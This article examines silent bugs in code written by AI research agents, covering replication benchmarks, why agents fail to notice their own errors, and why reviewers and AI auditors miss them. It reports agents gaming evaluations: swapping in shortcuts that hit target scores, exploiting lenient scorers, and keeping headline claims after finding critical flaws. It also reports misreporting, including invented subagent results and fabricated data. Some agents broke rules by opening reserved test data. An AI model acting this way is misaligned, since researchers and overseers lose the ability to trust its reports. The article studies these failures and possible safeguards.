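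The best agent passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing, slightly below the roughly 13% (0.365²) expected if success on each function were independent. With one function missing, agents using GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks when they could read the paper and 34.1% when they could not. They were mostly inferring the missing code from the code around it, so the one-function test hardly measured whether an agent could follow a published description. With four functions missing, agents without the paper failed every task.

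AutoExperiment also distinguishes between code that runs and code that is correct. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. The agents repaired the crash in 29.1% of runs but ended up with correct code in only 18.6%. So over a third of the repaired programs ran normally but gave a wrong result. The earlier experiment with Eurostat data had a similar outcome.

RExBench is closer to new research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes it as a benchmark in which agents have to implement 12 expert-devised extensions to published AI papers and their code. An agent can't pass such a task just by recalling the original program, although it can still build on code that people have already tested.

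The PaperBench, ResearchCodeBench and AutoExperiment scores come from models that are now well over a year old, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. But newer models still write code that runs without being correct.

### Thirty reproductions on a budget

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, built ABE-Ralph, a system that guides an agent through reproducing a paper and then checks the work. Each task starts with a contract, a file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, required components and expected results. The agent attempted 30 well-known machine-learning methods. Yu and colleagues report that 93% of the runs executed successfully, but they found only 13 of the 30 (43%) free of shortcuts. The other 17 had these faults, often several at once:

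| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the experiment is missing | 16 | No results on the main image dataset |
| The procedure is altered | 6 | A search model trains without the misleading passages it needs to learn from |
| The core method or comparison is missing | 5 | The baseline waits in a queue and never runs |
| The conclusion is reversed or weakened | 4 | A smaller network beats the full one on too little data |
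| Results have the wrong name | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

In 5 of the 17 faulty runs, the only faults were a missing dataset or a misnamed result, which are easy to notice. The other 12, or 40% of all 30 runs, had something closer to a silent bug, though that count includes a run in which training was simply unstable.

Skipping pretraining can make a reproduction misleading. PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, owes its performance to a special form of pretraining. The agent reproducing it had trouble downloading the pretrained weights, so it started from random ones and trained for three passes through 50,000 examples. The result was 55% worse than a rival model that PEGASUS is supposed to beat. Every line of code may have worked, but the score was for a different model from the published one. An agent reproducing the Vision Transformer, an image classifier, also skipped the pretraining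 and lost 20 percentage points of accuracy, which put the model behind older networks.

Scaling an experiment down is sometimes acceptable. One contract called for a smaller version of the experiment to run on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The agent then has to choose what to shrink. It can process fewer examples at a time without changing the method, provided it accumulates the gradients correctly. But if it shrinks the images or drops the pretraining, it may remove the conditions under which the method works. If the paper reports the change, readers can at least judge whether it was acceptable.

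Yu and colleagues also describe an agent that replaced a learned component with a lookup. This is plausible but poorly documented, because their table of examples and their appendix disagree about what happened. The task was to reproduce a system that answers questions by retrieving passages and passing them to a text generator. According to the table, the generator failed to compile, so the agent substituted exact string matching, which met the target score without any training. According to the appendix, the generator answered from memory whenever retrieval failed and got 1.8% of answers right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval worked. The table also lists a second system as an example of misnamed results, while the appendix describes it as a clean run.

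The checks have a similar problem. In the main text, the numerical check requires

sign(*m* − *b*) = sign(*m*\* − *b*\*) and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ *ε*,

where *m* is the agent's score for the new method, *b* is its baseline score, the asterisks mark the published values and *ε* is the tolerance. This improves on a simple tolerance. In the perplexity example, the inert method would score the same as the baseline if both runs shared a seed, so the difference would be zero and the check would fail. With different seeds, chance would still put it on the right side of the baseline about half the time.

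But the pseudocode in the appendix only checks that the results file contains entries for the right dataset and method. It never compares the scores. The check on the code's structure searches for the names of required components, so it would accept this:

```python
smoother = LabelSmoothing(0.1)            # the required component is present
loss = cross_entropy(logits, labels)      # but the loss never uses it
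```

In a third check, a language model reviews the agent's report, which may well describe label smoothing as on when it was off. If the software follows the pseudocode, some of the 13 clean runs could contain silent bugs.

### Letting the agent choose the pass mark

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports better results on fewer papers. Its workflow, Paper-replication, makes an agent list a paper's computational claims as targets and decide how to judge each one before looking at the result. For every target, the agent must record the run, the code, the random seed and the passages of the paper that justify the implementation. Automatic checks reject figures copied from the paper. Codex, running GPT-5.4, made three independent attempts at each of four papers on physics and dynamical systems, without access to the authors' code.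 It matched every target in all twelve runs, 158 in total.

That perfect record depends on rules the agent wrote. For one paper, the agent listed 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third. For another, it chose the same type of rule in all three runs for only 5 of 11 claims. It might compare a number with the paper's in one run and check only for the right general pattern in another.

Hans and Bilionis checked 39 numerical results against thresholds they had set themselves, mostly based on the accuracy each paper reported, and 37 passed. One of the two failures was a 4.8% error in solving Schrödinger's equation, where the threshold was 1%. The other was a 16.4% error in a coefficient of a fluid equation, where the threshold was 10%. Both had counted as matches under the agent's own rules.

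A result within the threshold could still come from code with a bug. In three attempts to estimate another coefficient, the agent's errors were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All three pass a 10% threshold, though the largest is about 500 times the smallest. If a bug had raised the error from 0.14% to 5%, the result would still have passed and looked like ordinary variation between runs.

The choice of papers also helped the agent. Three of the four date from 2016 or 2017 and introduced methods that many people have since implemented, so GPT-5.4 had probably seen similar code in training. Bilionis co-wrote the fourth. The runs show that an agent can rebuild such methods from the text in 1 to 13 hours, but they are weaker evidence that it could do the same for an unfamiliar method.

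### Redrawing a missing figure

Developers now train agents to replicate research as well as testing them on it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks from 100 papers by blanking out one results figure at a time. An agent has one hour, using a seventh of a high-end GPU, to redo the experiment, scaled down if necessary, and draw the figure. The team used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs Codex much as a researcher would, and kept the other 68 for testing.

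On the held-out tasks, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 60% of the time. It did so by running more of the experiment, supporting the paper's claim better, and producing a figure closer to the paper's. Its code only matched Claude's in how well it implemented what the paper described.

Falck and colleagues read some of the runs in which Faraday's lead was largest and found several where a rival had bypassed the mechanism under test. One experiment was meant to test whether an agent playing *Minecraft* can learn skills in one phase and reuse them on new tasks. Claude wrote the skill library by hand and included the skills that solved the new tasks, so the agent had nothing left to learn. In another, Codex was supposed to train a model on simulated materials at a low temperature and test it at a high one. It drew both datasets from the same function, which had no temperature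 setting, but the figure's axis still showed a change in temperature.

These cases come from the rivals' worst defeats, so they don't show how often such faults occur. Warning an agent about the faults does not seem to be enough to prevent them. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final version named the specific failures, but Codex scored hardly any better.

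GPT-5.5 scored each run against a rubric written by Claude Opus 4.7. On tasks chosen because GPT-5.5 and a simpler judge disagreed, the correlation between GPT-5.5's rankings and those of human experts was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is equivalent to agreeing on which of two runs is better about 60% of the time. The correlation between the experts' own rankings was also low, at 0.30, which is equivalent to agreeing about 65% of the time.

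*KLong* (2026) also trains an agent on replication, using rubrics that a model writes from each paper and its official code. This training will probably raise rubric scores, but it rewards whatever the judge accepts. If the judge overlooks a component that does nothing, the training does not discourage the mistake.

### When the paper is too vague

Some of the best evidence on missing details comes from outside machine learning. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analyses in 48 papers from economics and political science. An earlier project had confirmed that the original code reproduced each paper's results. The agents received the data, a methods description that a model had extracted from the paper, and the results tables with the numbers removed. They never saw the code or the paper itself.

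The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, left about a fifth of the regression coefficients blank. When it did produce one, the sign was right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". Over 80% of its coefficients fell within the original's 95% confidence interval, but only 43% came within 2% of the published value. The same model in a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent, got 78% of the signs right and came within 2% on only 21% of coefficients. Kohler and colleagues attribute much of the difference to effort, since the OpenCode agent used over twice as many tokens and took 35 minutes per paper instead of 8.

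A language model then compared the agents' code with the original code to find the causes of the discrepancies. The largest group came from papers that described the analysis incompletely or contradicted their own code. Agents' mistakes caused the second largest group. Many of the rest came from missing data or from errors in the extracted descriptions.

One paper did not specify how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that the Democrats were party 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed they were party 200, as in the original analysis, and both scripts ran. Another paper reported an F-statistic without specifying which kind. One agent used its statistics library's default, while the other worked out which kind the original analysis had used and computed it by hand.

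The division of blame between papers and agents is less clear than it seems. A vague sentence counts as the paper's fault only when the agent guesses its meaning wrong, so the same papers would look clearer if the agent guessed correctly more often. The model that assigned the blame could also have misclassified some errors.

Many of the largest discrepancies were harmless. For example, a coefficient could be a hundred times too big because the paper reported dollars and the data was in cents. Like the second agent in the perplexity example, these programs ran the right analysis but produced the wrong number.

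The same agent could also produce different results on different runs. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers. The overall grade for a table usually changed little, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. The data had not changed, so the differences came from choices the agents made while writing the code. A researcher who asked for the analysis once would see only one of these results, and its standard error would not account for this variation.

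### New research has no answer key

A higher replication score is good evidence that an agent can turn a clear description into working code, which new experiments also require. Most new experiments combine familiar parts, such as a standard training loop and a common metric, with one new idea. But if an experiment has ten parts and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

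A score also doesn't show how the agent fails. Suppose that out of 100 programs an older agent writes, 50 crash, 20 finish with a wrong number and 30 are correct. For a newer agent, 5 crash, 20 finish with a wrong number and 75 are correct. The score has risen from 30% to 75%, but 20 programs still have silent bugs. Benchmarks could show whether this is happening by reporting crashes and wrong results separately, as AutoExperiment did.

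Replication also gives an agent help that it won't have in new research. PaperBench supplied clarifications from the original authors, even though the conference had selected all 20 papers for special presentation. The agents in Paper-replication could read the published results while they worked, and they discarded 25 runs, some because a plausible choice turned out to be wrong. Published results serve as an imperfect test oracle, and without them an agent may stop at the first plausible choice.

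Agents also seem to have more trouble with unfamiliar methods. Every agent that Falck and colleagues tested did worse on more recent papers, perhaps because the training data contained less about them or because the experiments needed more computing power. Kohler and colleagues found no such drop when they compared five papers from before the models' training cutoff with five from after it. That sample is tiny, but the difference would make sense if agents struggle with new methods more than with new papers. A 2026 economics paper may still use a regression that textbooks have explained for decades, while a new machine-learning method isn't in any textbook and the agent may be the first to implement it.

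Kohler and colleagues found the mix-up over party codes because they could check against a published table and the original code. In a new study, with neither to check against, the wrong party's coefficient would have appeared in the paper under the heading "Democrats".

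## Why do agents not notice their own silent bugs?

Many silent bugs survive to the final report, even though the agent wrote the code, has the data, and may need only seconds to run an extra check. Several explanations are plausible, but some have much better evidence than others. In many cases, the agent noticed a problem and reported the result anyway.

### A clean exit is weak evidence

While an agent works, its main feedback is whether the script finished and what number it printed. The newer agent in the earlier example had 5 crashes and 20 wrong numbers in 100 programs. Before it runs one of these programs, the chance of a silent bug is 20%. After a clean exit, the chance is 20/95, or 21%, because a clean exit rules out only a crash. Looking at the number helps only if wrong numbers tend to look odd. If the agent spots and discards a quarter of the programs with wrong numbers, 15 of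 the remaining 90 (17%) are still wrong.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. Each model had to write a Python function that computed the answer, which counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference. Accuracy among the general-purpose models ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on.

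Many of the failures occurred even though the models had the relevant knowledge. They picked the right formula and then lost track of a constraint a few steps later, or named one parameter and used another. Even strong models fell back on a standard method when the problem's conditions ruled it out. A program with such a mistake can run normally and return a number of a reasonable size.

Ran and colleagues also gave models a different set of 670 problems, both with and without four answers to choose from. When a model's answer was far off without the options, it often computed the same wrong value with them and then chose the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list. The mismatch should have been a warning, although picking the nearest option is sensible in an exam, and some of the answer keys were faulty.

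The study is good evidence that code that runs can still be wrong, but weaker evidence about why agents don't notice the errors. It measured the models' answers but not whether the models doubted them, and some of the weaker models' programs failed to run.

### The same misunderstanding in the code and its test

Agents often test their own code, but a test can't catch a misunderstanding that it shares with the code. An agent that doesn't know that the Transformers library shifts the labels itself might write this:

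```python
def make_labels(ids):
    return ids[1:] + [-100]       # shift left by hand

assert make_labels([1, 2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3, 4, -100]     # passes
```

The function does exactly what the agent intended, so the test passes, and the library then shifts the labels a second time.

Suppose 20% of programs have a bug and a test by an independent author would miss a tenth of the bugs. Then 2% of programs would have a bug that the test missed. If half the bugs come from misunderstandings that are also built into the test, it misses all of those and a tenth of the others, and the figure rises to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 11%.

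*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a working data table from one web-programming toolkit as a reusable library in another. In six runs, the agents couldn't use the researchers' 222 tests of how the table should behave, so they wrote their own. Each agent stopped when it judged its work complete, but the libraries passed only 148 to 189 of the researchers' tests. The agents' own tests didn't cover how the table responds to clicking and dragging. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

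In twelve other runs, the agents could run the researchers' tests but not read the test code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour in a demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing.

Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing methods in the library with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, because the demonstration page had its own copy of the resizing code. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29 tests, while the other 17 still passed.

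The no-op result shows that a passing test is evidence only about the code it runs. The agents hadn't written those tests, so the result isn't an example of a shared misunderstanding. The six runs without the researchers' tests are more relevant, but they involve missing features in a web component, and Ma and colleagues didn't compare the agents' tests with tests by another agent. Shared misunderstandings almost certainly let bugs through, but we don't know how often this happens in experiment code.

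### Surprising results get more scrutiny

People tend to look for a bug when a result contradicts what they expected, and to move on when it doesn't. If agents do the same, their debugging can bias their results.

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes that it expects to help but that have no effect. Bugs raise the score by 5 points in ten of the experiments and lower it by 5 points in another ten. If the agent does no debugging, the errors cancel and the average measured effect is zero. If it investigates every drop, fixes those ten bugs, and accepts every rise, the average becomes 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5 points, so its results are more misleading on average even though it has halved the number of bugs.

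More generally, suppose a bug occurs with probability *p* and is equally likely to shift a result up or down by *δ*. If the agent catches a share *c*₋ of the bugs that give unwelcome results and a share *c*₊ of those that give welcome ones, then

average bias = *pδ*(*c*₋ − *c*₊) / 2.

The bias disappears if the agent checks both kinds of result equally carefully.

There is little direct evidence that agents check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. The best example comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents spent six days on research questions from two unpublished papers. One agent was looking for a way to detect changes in a model's input data and had concluded that a certain approach doesn't work. When a replication on a second model seemed to reverse this finding, the agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error. It was right to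 check, but one case can't show whether it would also have checked a replication that agreed with its conclusion. Because the agent expected a negative result, selective checking would have left a null result unchecked here, not an apparent improvement.

A strange result doesn't always lead to debugging, either. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. The agent set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It already had an explanation that didn't involve its own code, which may be why it didn't look for a bug.

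### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks. An AI judge then read the code, logs and report from each of the 800 runs. In 660 runs (82.5%), the agent wrote down a critical problem during its review and then reported the conclusion unchanged.

In one run, an agent compared a simple model with a neural network at forecasting how much heating and cooling buildings need. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had an R² of 0.076, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. Its review called the network almost certainly broken and the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the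 network or adding a naive forecast for comparison would have taken little work.

Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check their work, revise it and question how they got there. All eight combinations had similar problems, but this doesn't show that the models are at fault, because all eight also worked under the same procedure, in which nothing forced the agent to act on its review. Agents might do much better with a harness that rejected any report with an unresolved critical flaw, which Fei and colleagues say they did not test.

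The 82.5% is also approximate. On 50 runs that people had labelled, 85.4% of the failures the judge flagged were real, and it found 80.7% of the failures people had found. Those two figures cover all 45 types of failure together, and the human experts were less confident about this type than about contradictions between a report and its code. The "critical problem" could be a weak design rather than a bug.

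The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* responded to criticism in much the same way. Their self-reviews never recommended accepting the papers, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both had resources to spare. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget for model use unspent, and one settled on a method after five of the 42 hours it had planned for open-ended exploration.

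Running out of money doesn't seem to make an agent more careful, though. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and its experiments were still too small. The researchers did not count bugs in any of these runs, so we can't tell whether more checking would have found any.

Agents may also judge their own work too kindly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a later round of Epoch AI's test, in which none of six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference could keep its own faulty result even after seeing a correct one. This is only indirect evidence about silent bugs, because preferring worse work is different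 from overlooking an error in the code.

### Rules that stay in the plan

One remedy is to tell the agent in advance what to do. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper this way, three of which failed. One group of agents wrote detailed plans, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments.

In one of the failures, the plan was to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a method that searches through possible action sequences. Training was so slow that the agent hit a time limit with only 1% of the steps finished. The agent treated the slowness as a bug and started rewriting the script around a simpler, standard method without the search. A script like that could run without errors while testing a different idea from the one planned.

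The agent also made up hyperparameters, such as learning rates, instead of reading them from the plan. Trehan and Chopra added a settings file and an instruction to use it, but the agent did not reliably follow such instructions. Some of its other mistakes, such as using outdated commands, were easier to notice because they tend to cause errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which are old models by now, wrote the code.

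Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes a more recent project, in which an autonomous program studied live recordings of the band Goose. The program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. The rules told it to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. Its code did something like this:

```python
pairs = list(combinations(performances, 2))
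random.shuffle(pairs)
cut = int(0.8 * len(pairs))
train, test = pairs[:cut], pairs[cut:]     # no pair is in both lists
```

No pair appears in both lists, but the same performance can appear in both as part of different pairs. Even if each performance belonged to only five pairs, the chance that a performance in the test list never appeared in training would be about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The program could therefore score well by recognising recordings from training, and its score fell when Meiklejohn corrected the split.

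Meiklejohn then started again with stricter written rules. One required the program to find the boundaries between composed and improvised music separately for each song, instead of treating the first and last ninety seconds as composed, but the new code used ninety seconds anyway. Another reserved 25 recordings for a single final test, but the program opened 22 of them while still choosing its method. The old project's files were still in the folder when the new one began, so the ninety-second cutoff may have come from them and not from a habit of the model.

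These are a few projects described by the people who ran them, so they can't show how often agents break written rules. Fei and colleagues' judge found code that differed from the stated method in 72.1% of runs, which gives a rough idea of how common the wider problem is. In some of those runs, though, the agent may have written the code first and described it badly afterwards. The cases from Meiklejohn and from Trehan and Chopra are better evidence that agents break written rules, because the rules existed before the code.

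Agents also break rules that are easy to check. Both papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* exceeded a nine-page limit the agents had been told about. Falck and colleagues tried rewritten instructions on Codex, and their results suggest that better wording may not help much. Meiklejohn's answer is to enforce the rules in software, for example by blocking access to the reserved recordings until the method is final.

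### When agents do find errors

Agents do sometimes catch errors, including errors in code that people gave them. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system in which Claude agents spend up to an hour at a time looking for better solutions to problems in mathematics and computing. Ganesan wrote the scoring programs and other supporting code with an AI assistant. Several agents reported faults in this material:

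- Two agents found that a program for checking solutions crashed because someone had left placeholders in it.
- One noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical.
- Another found that a step in the supplied code produced "not a number" in place of a gradient at a point that was part of the best known solution.

Only the duplicate files resemble a silent bug, because a crash and a "not a number" are visible symptoms. Agents also didn't always avoid faults they noticed. They exploited overly generous scoring programs four times, and in two of those cases they mentioned the loophole in their own reports.

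*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* has an example with less obvious symptoms. The main agent in each project delegated work to subagents and had instructions to double-check their reports. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent had caught all five.

An instruction to check is not always enough. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent chose the problem of sorting 31 numbers with as few fixed comparisons as possible, where the record is 180, and wrote the scoring rule itself. It meant to give a score of 0 for 186 comparisons and 1 for 175, but it entered the two ends of the range in the wrong order. The formula became

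score = (comparisons − 175) / 11,

so the starting solution with 186 comparisons got a perfect 1.0, the record got 5/11 ≈ 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have got only 4/11 ≈ 0.364.

A second agent audited the task, but it read the scale the way the first had intended and gave the record's score as 6/11 ≈ 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 didn't match but did not work out why. The bug did no damage because no agent found a solution with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in another task and caught it before any agent started work.

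| Case | Who made the error | What could have revealed it | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing checker | Person with an AI assistant | An error message | Reported it |
| Misreported results | Other agents | An instruction to double-check | Caught all five |
| Reversed score | Another agent | Two scores that disagreed | Noticed, but missed the cause |
| Broken neural network | The same agent | An R² far below the usual range | Noticed, but kept the headline |
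| Token budget too low | The same agent | 22% of runs with no answer | Reported it as a finding |
| Leaking data split | The same agent | The same recording on both sides | Missed it |

In the successful cases, the agent had either a visible failure or a specific report to check. The error was also someone else's, which may matter if agents favour their own work. An instruction to double-check a particular report may be easier to follow than a general rule about data, because the agent has to produce an answer instead of remembering a constraint while it does something else.

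These cases aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations, and they probably make agents look better at finding other people's errors than they are, because errors that everybody misses don't get written down. A person reading the logs found at least one silent fault in Ganesan's own code, which read a count of layout errors from the first pass of a chip-design program instead of the last. A fairer test would give agents the same faulty script, tell half of them that they wrote it and the other half that a colleague did, and give half of each group a known correct result.

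## Why do reviewers not notice them?

Most reviewers see only the paper. If the code computed a wrong number, the agent copies it into the table, the abstract and the discussion, so the paper is consistent. A reader who sees that a model got 60% of the questions right can't tell that the scoring code rejected correct answers to another 30% because of brackets.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist, develop a program that classifies sequences of coloured shapes and write papers about the results. They reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems, so a program that had learned the true rule would score only about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the data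 or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Luo and colleagues knew the scores were too high because they had reversed the labels themselves, but another reader might have thought the method beat the previous best by 20 to 30 points.

A paper can also make sense from start to finish even when its program doesn't work at all. Meng and colleagues describe a paper that defined its own test, ran controlled comparisons with a baseline and drew reasonable conclusions. When they scored the submitted program with the benchmark's evaluator, the run crashed because the program had not produced a valid solution.

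### One auditor, with and without the code

Luo and colleagues also measured how much a reviewer loses by seeing only the paper. They looked for four faults in projects by the same two systems:

- inappropriate benchmark selection, such as testing only on easy datasets;
- data leakage;
- metric misuse, which means reporting the measures that flatter a method instead of those that fit the research question;
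- post-hoc selection bias, which means running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score.

Luo and colleagues put together 200 cases for each fault, half with the fault and half without. The systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers added some of these faults by hand. For example, they created a leak by changing an agent's code so that the training set included the test set, then editing the logs to match.

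The auditor was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the original task, a list of warning signs for one fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. It then had to say whether the fault was present. (The research systems ran on their default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the AI Scientist's code.)

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | F1, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, with logs and code |
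|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 0.61 | 72.5% | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 0.46 | 80.0% | 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 0.45 | 73.5% | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 0.41 | 70.0% | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 0.48 | 74.0% | 0.75 |

Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of about 0.5, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers.

For metric misuse, the auditor with only the paper flagged 42 of the 100 faulty cases and 44 of the 100 sound ones. With the logs and code, it flagged 76 of the faulty cases and 29 of the sound ones. When a paper reports one measure, a reviewer can't tell from the paper whether the code computed only that measure or computed two and dropped the worse one. In one of Luo and colleagues' own baselines, the same predictions scored 68.0% on a measure that gives more weight to sequences with many shapes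 and 71.5% on one that gives more weight to sequences with many colours. A paper could report only the higher score even though the log would show both.

A metric that is wrong by accident is just as hard to spot. The paper reports "90% recall" for the toxicity filter that labels everything harmless, and a reviewer would have to read the code to see that the function pooled the messages. Luo and colleagues' definition covers metrics chosen to flatter the results, though, so their figures don't directly measure how often an auditor would catch an accidental error.

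Even with the logs and code, the auditor would raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose 10 papers in 100 misuse a metric. At the rates above, the auditor would flag about 8 of those 10 and 26 of the other 90, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

The design of the test partly determined the leakage result. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and the logs, but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, it contained no evidence of the leak, and no one reading only the paper could have done better than chance. Real leaks can also be missing from the paper, as when the program that studied the band's recordings reported a clean split. The test also had no condition with only the code or only the logs, so it doesn't show which helped more.

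*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites higher accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5%, apparently from a later version of the work. A stronger model doesn't remove the problem either. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from a research agent's report, altered 25 of them and asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the altered ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it could search the agent's records and 0.268 when it had only the report. The model could also answer "uncertain", which counted as not flagging the claim, so the lower score may reflect its declining to guess.

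AI reviewers also missed over 85% of the faults that FabScore found.

AI reviewers do much better when the error is in the text. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A silent bug likewise leaves nothing in the text to object to. Litvak did not count false alarms. Results also depend heavily on the tool. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that two open-weight models designed to review machine-learning papers caught under 3% of the errors planted in such papers.

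### Eight researchers and 36 errors

Human reviewers seem to give code little attention. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist who compared reviews of a paper from a Nature-family journal praised the human reviewers and wrote that the AI reviewers did better only at checking the code. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), an AI reviewer found analyses that had been run on simulated instead of real data. The human reviewers had not mentioned this problem.

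Queen and colleagues tested whether people find errors when they do have the code. They started from an agent's project on predicting how mutations affect proteins, had a language model write it up as a paper, and planted 36 errors in the text. Each error misrepresented the agent's code or logs. They left out errors that were too obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available.

Eight machine-learning researchers then had one hour each, which they timed themselves. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code, and could search for keywords but not use AI. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an audit agent, a language model that could read all the material and answer questions about it.

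| | Paper and code | With records and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without AI found one planted error in total. People with an audit agent did much better, but each still missed about 90% of the errors on average.

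With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A second find by the group without AI would have halved the ratio of 14 to 1. Even if everyone with an audit agent had beaten everyone without one, two random groups of four would split that cleanly about 3% of the time (2 in 70). The comparison also doesn't isolate the audit agent's effect, because the other group had no AI and no saved records. An ordinary coding assistant might have closed much of the gap. The 20 unmatched reports from the group without AI may also include real problems that nobody had planted.

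In this experiment, the text was wrong and the code showed what the text should have said. With a silent bug, the paper can match the code, so the reviewer has to work out what the code should have done. That is probably harder, and the experiment didn't test it.

An audit agent did find a real fault in the same project. It traced stored predictions used by the research agent to a download of held-out test data, which the research agent had instructions to avoid. Queen and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with stricter controls. Audit agents make mistakes too. The audit agent withdrew a claim of statistical error after one participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

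### Reviewers who approve code they don't understand

Inside AI companies, the people responsible for the code may not read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

They also studied code review in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no detectable AI involvement, but their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 rate for those changes and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

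The drop in comments per line may come from the growth in code rather than from declining attention. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the number of comments per line would fall to about 35% of its old level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but examining each line less closely. The data comes from public projects, so it doesn't show what happens inside AI companies.

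Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the people responsible at short notice. Those people can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the team has to pause its development and any release that depends on it until somebody can.

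In one example, a five-person team has a harness that trains models in many configurations, gives each a score that combines several metrics, and passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the code. The automated tests pass, and people have reviewed every change. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team lead answers that the harness excludes it. The code actually fills in each missing metric with the median of the completed runs, and the lead doesn't know whether such a run has ever been chosen as the best.

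The case is fictional. Claude Fable generated it and Bodkin and colleagues edited it, so it is no evidence that the audits work or that anyone has made this mistake. But the fault is plausible, and a small example shows what it could do. Suppose the combined score is the average of accuracy and safety:

| Run | Accuracy | Safety | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| B | 74 | 80 | 77 |
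| C | 72 | 84 | 78 |
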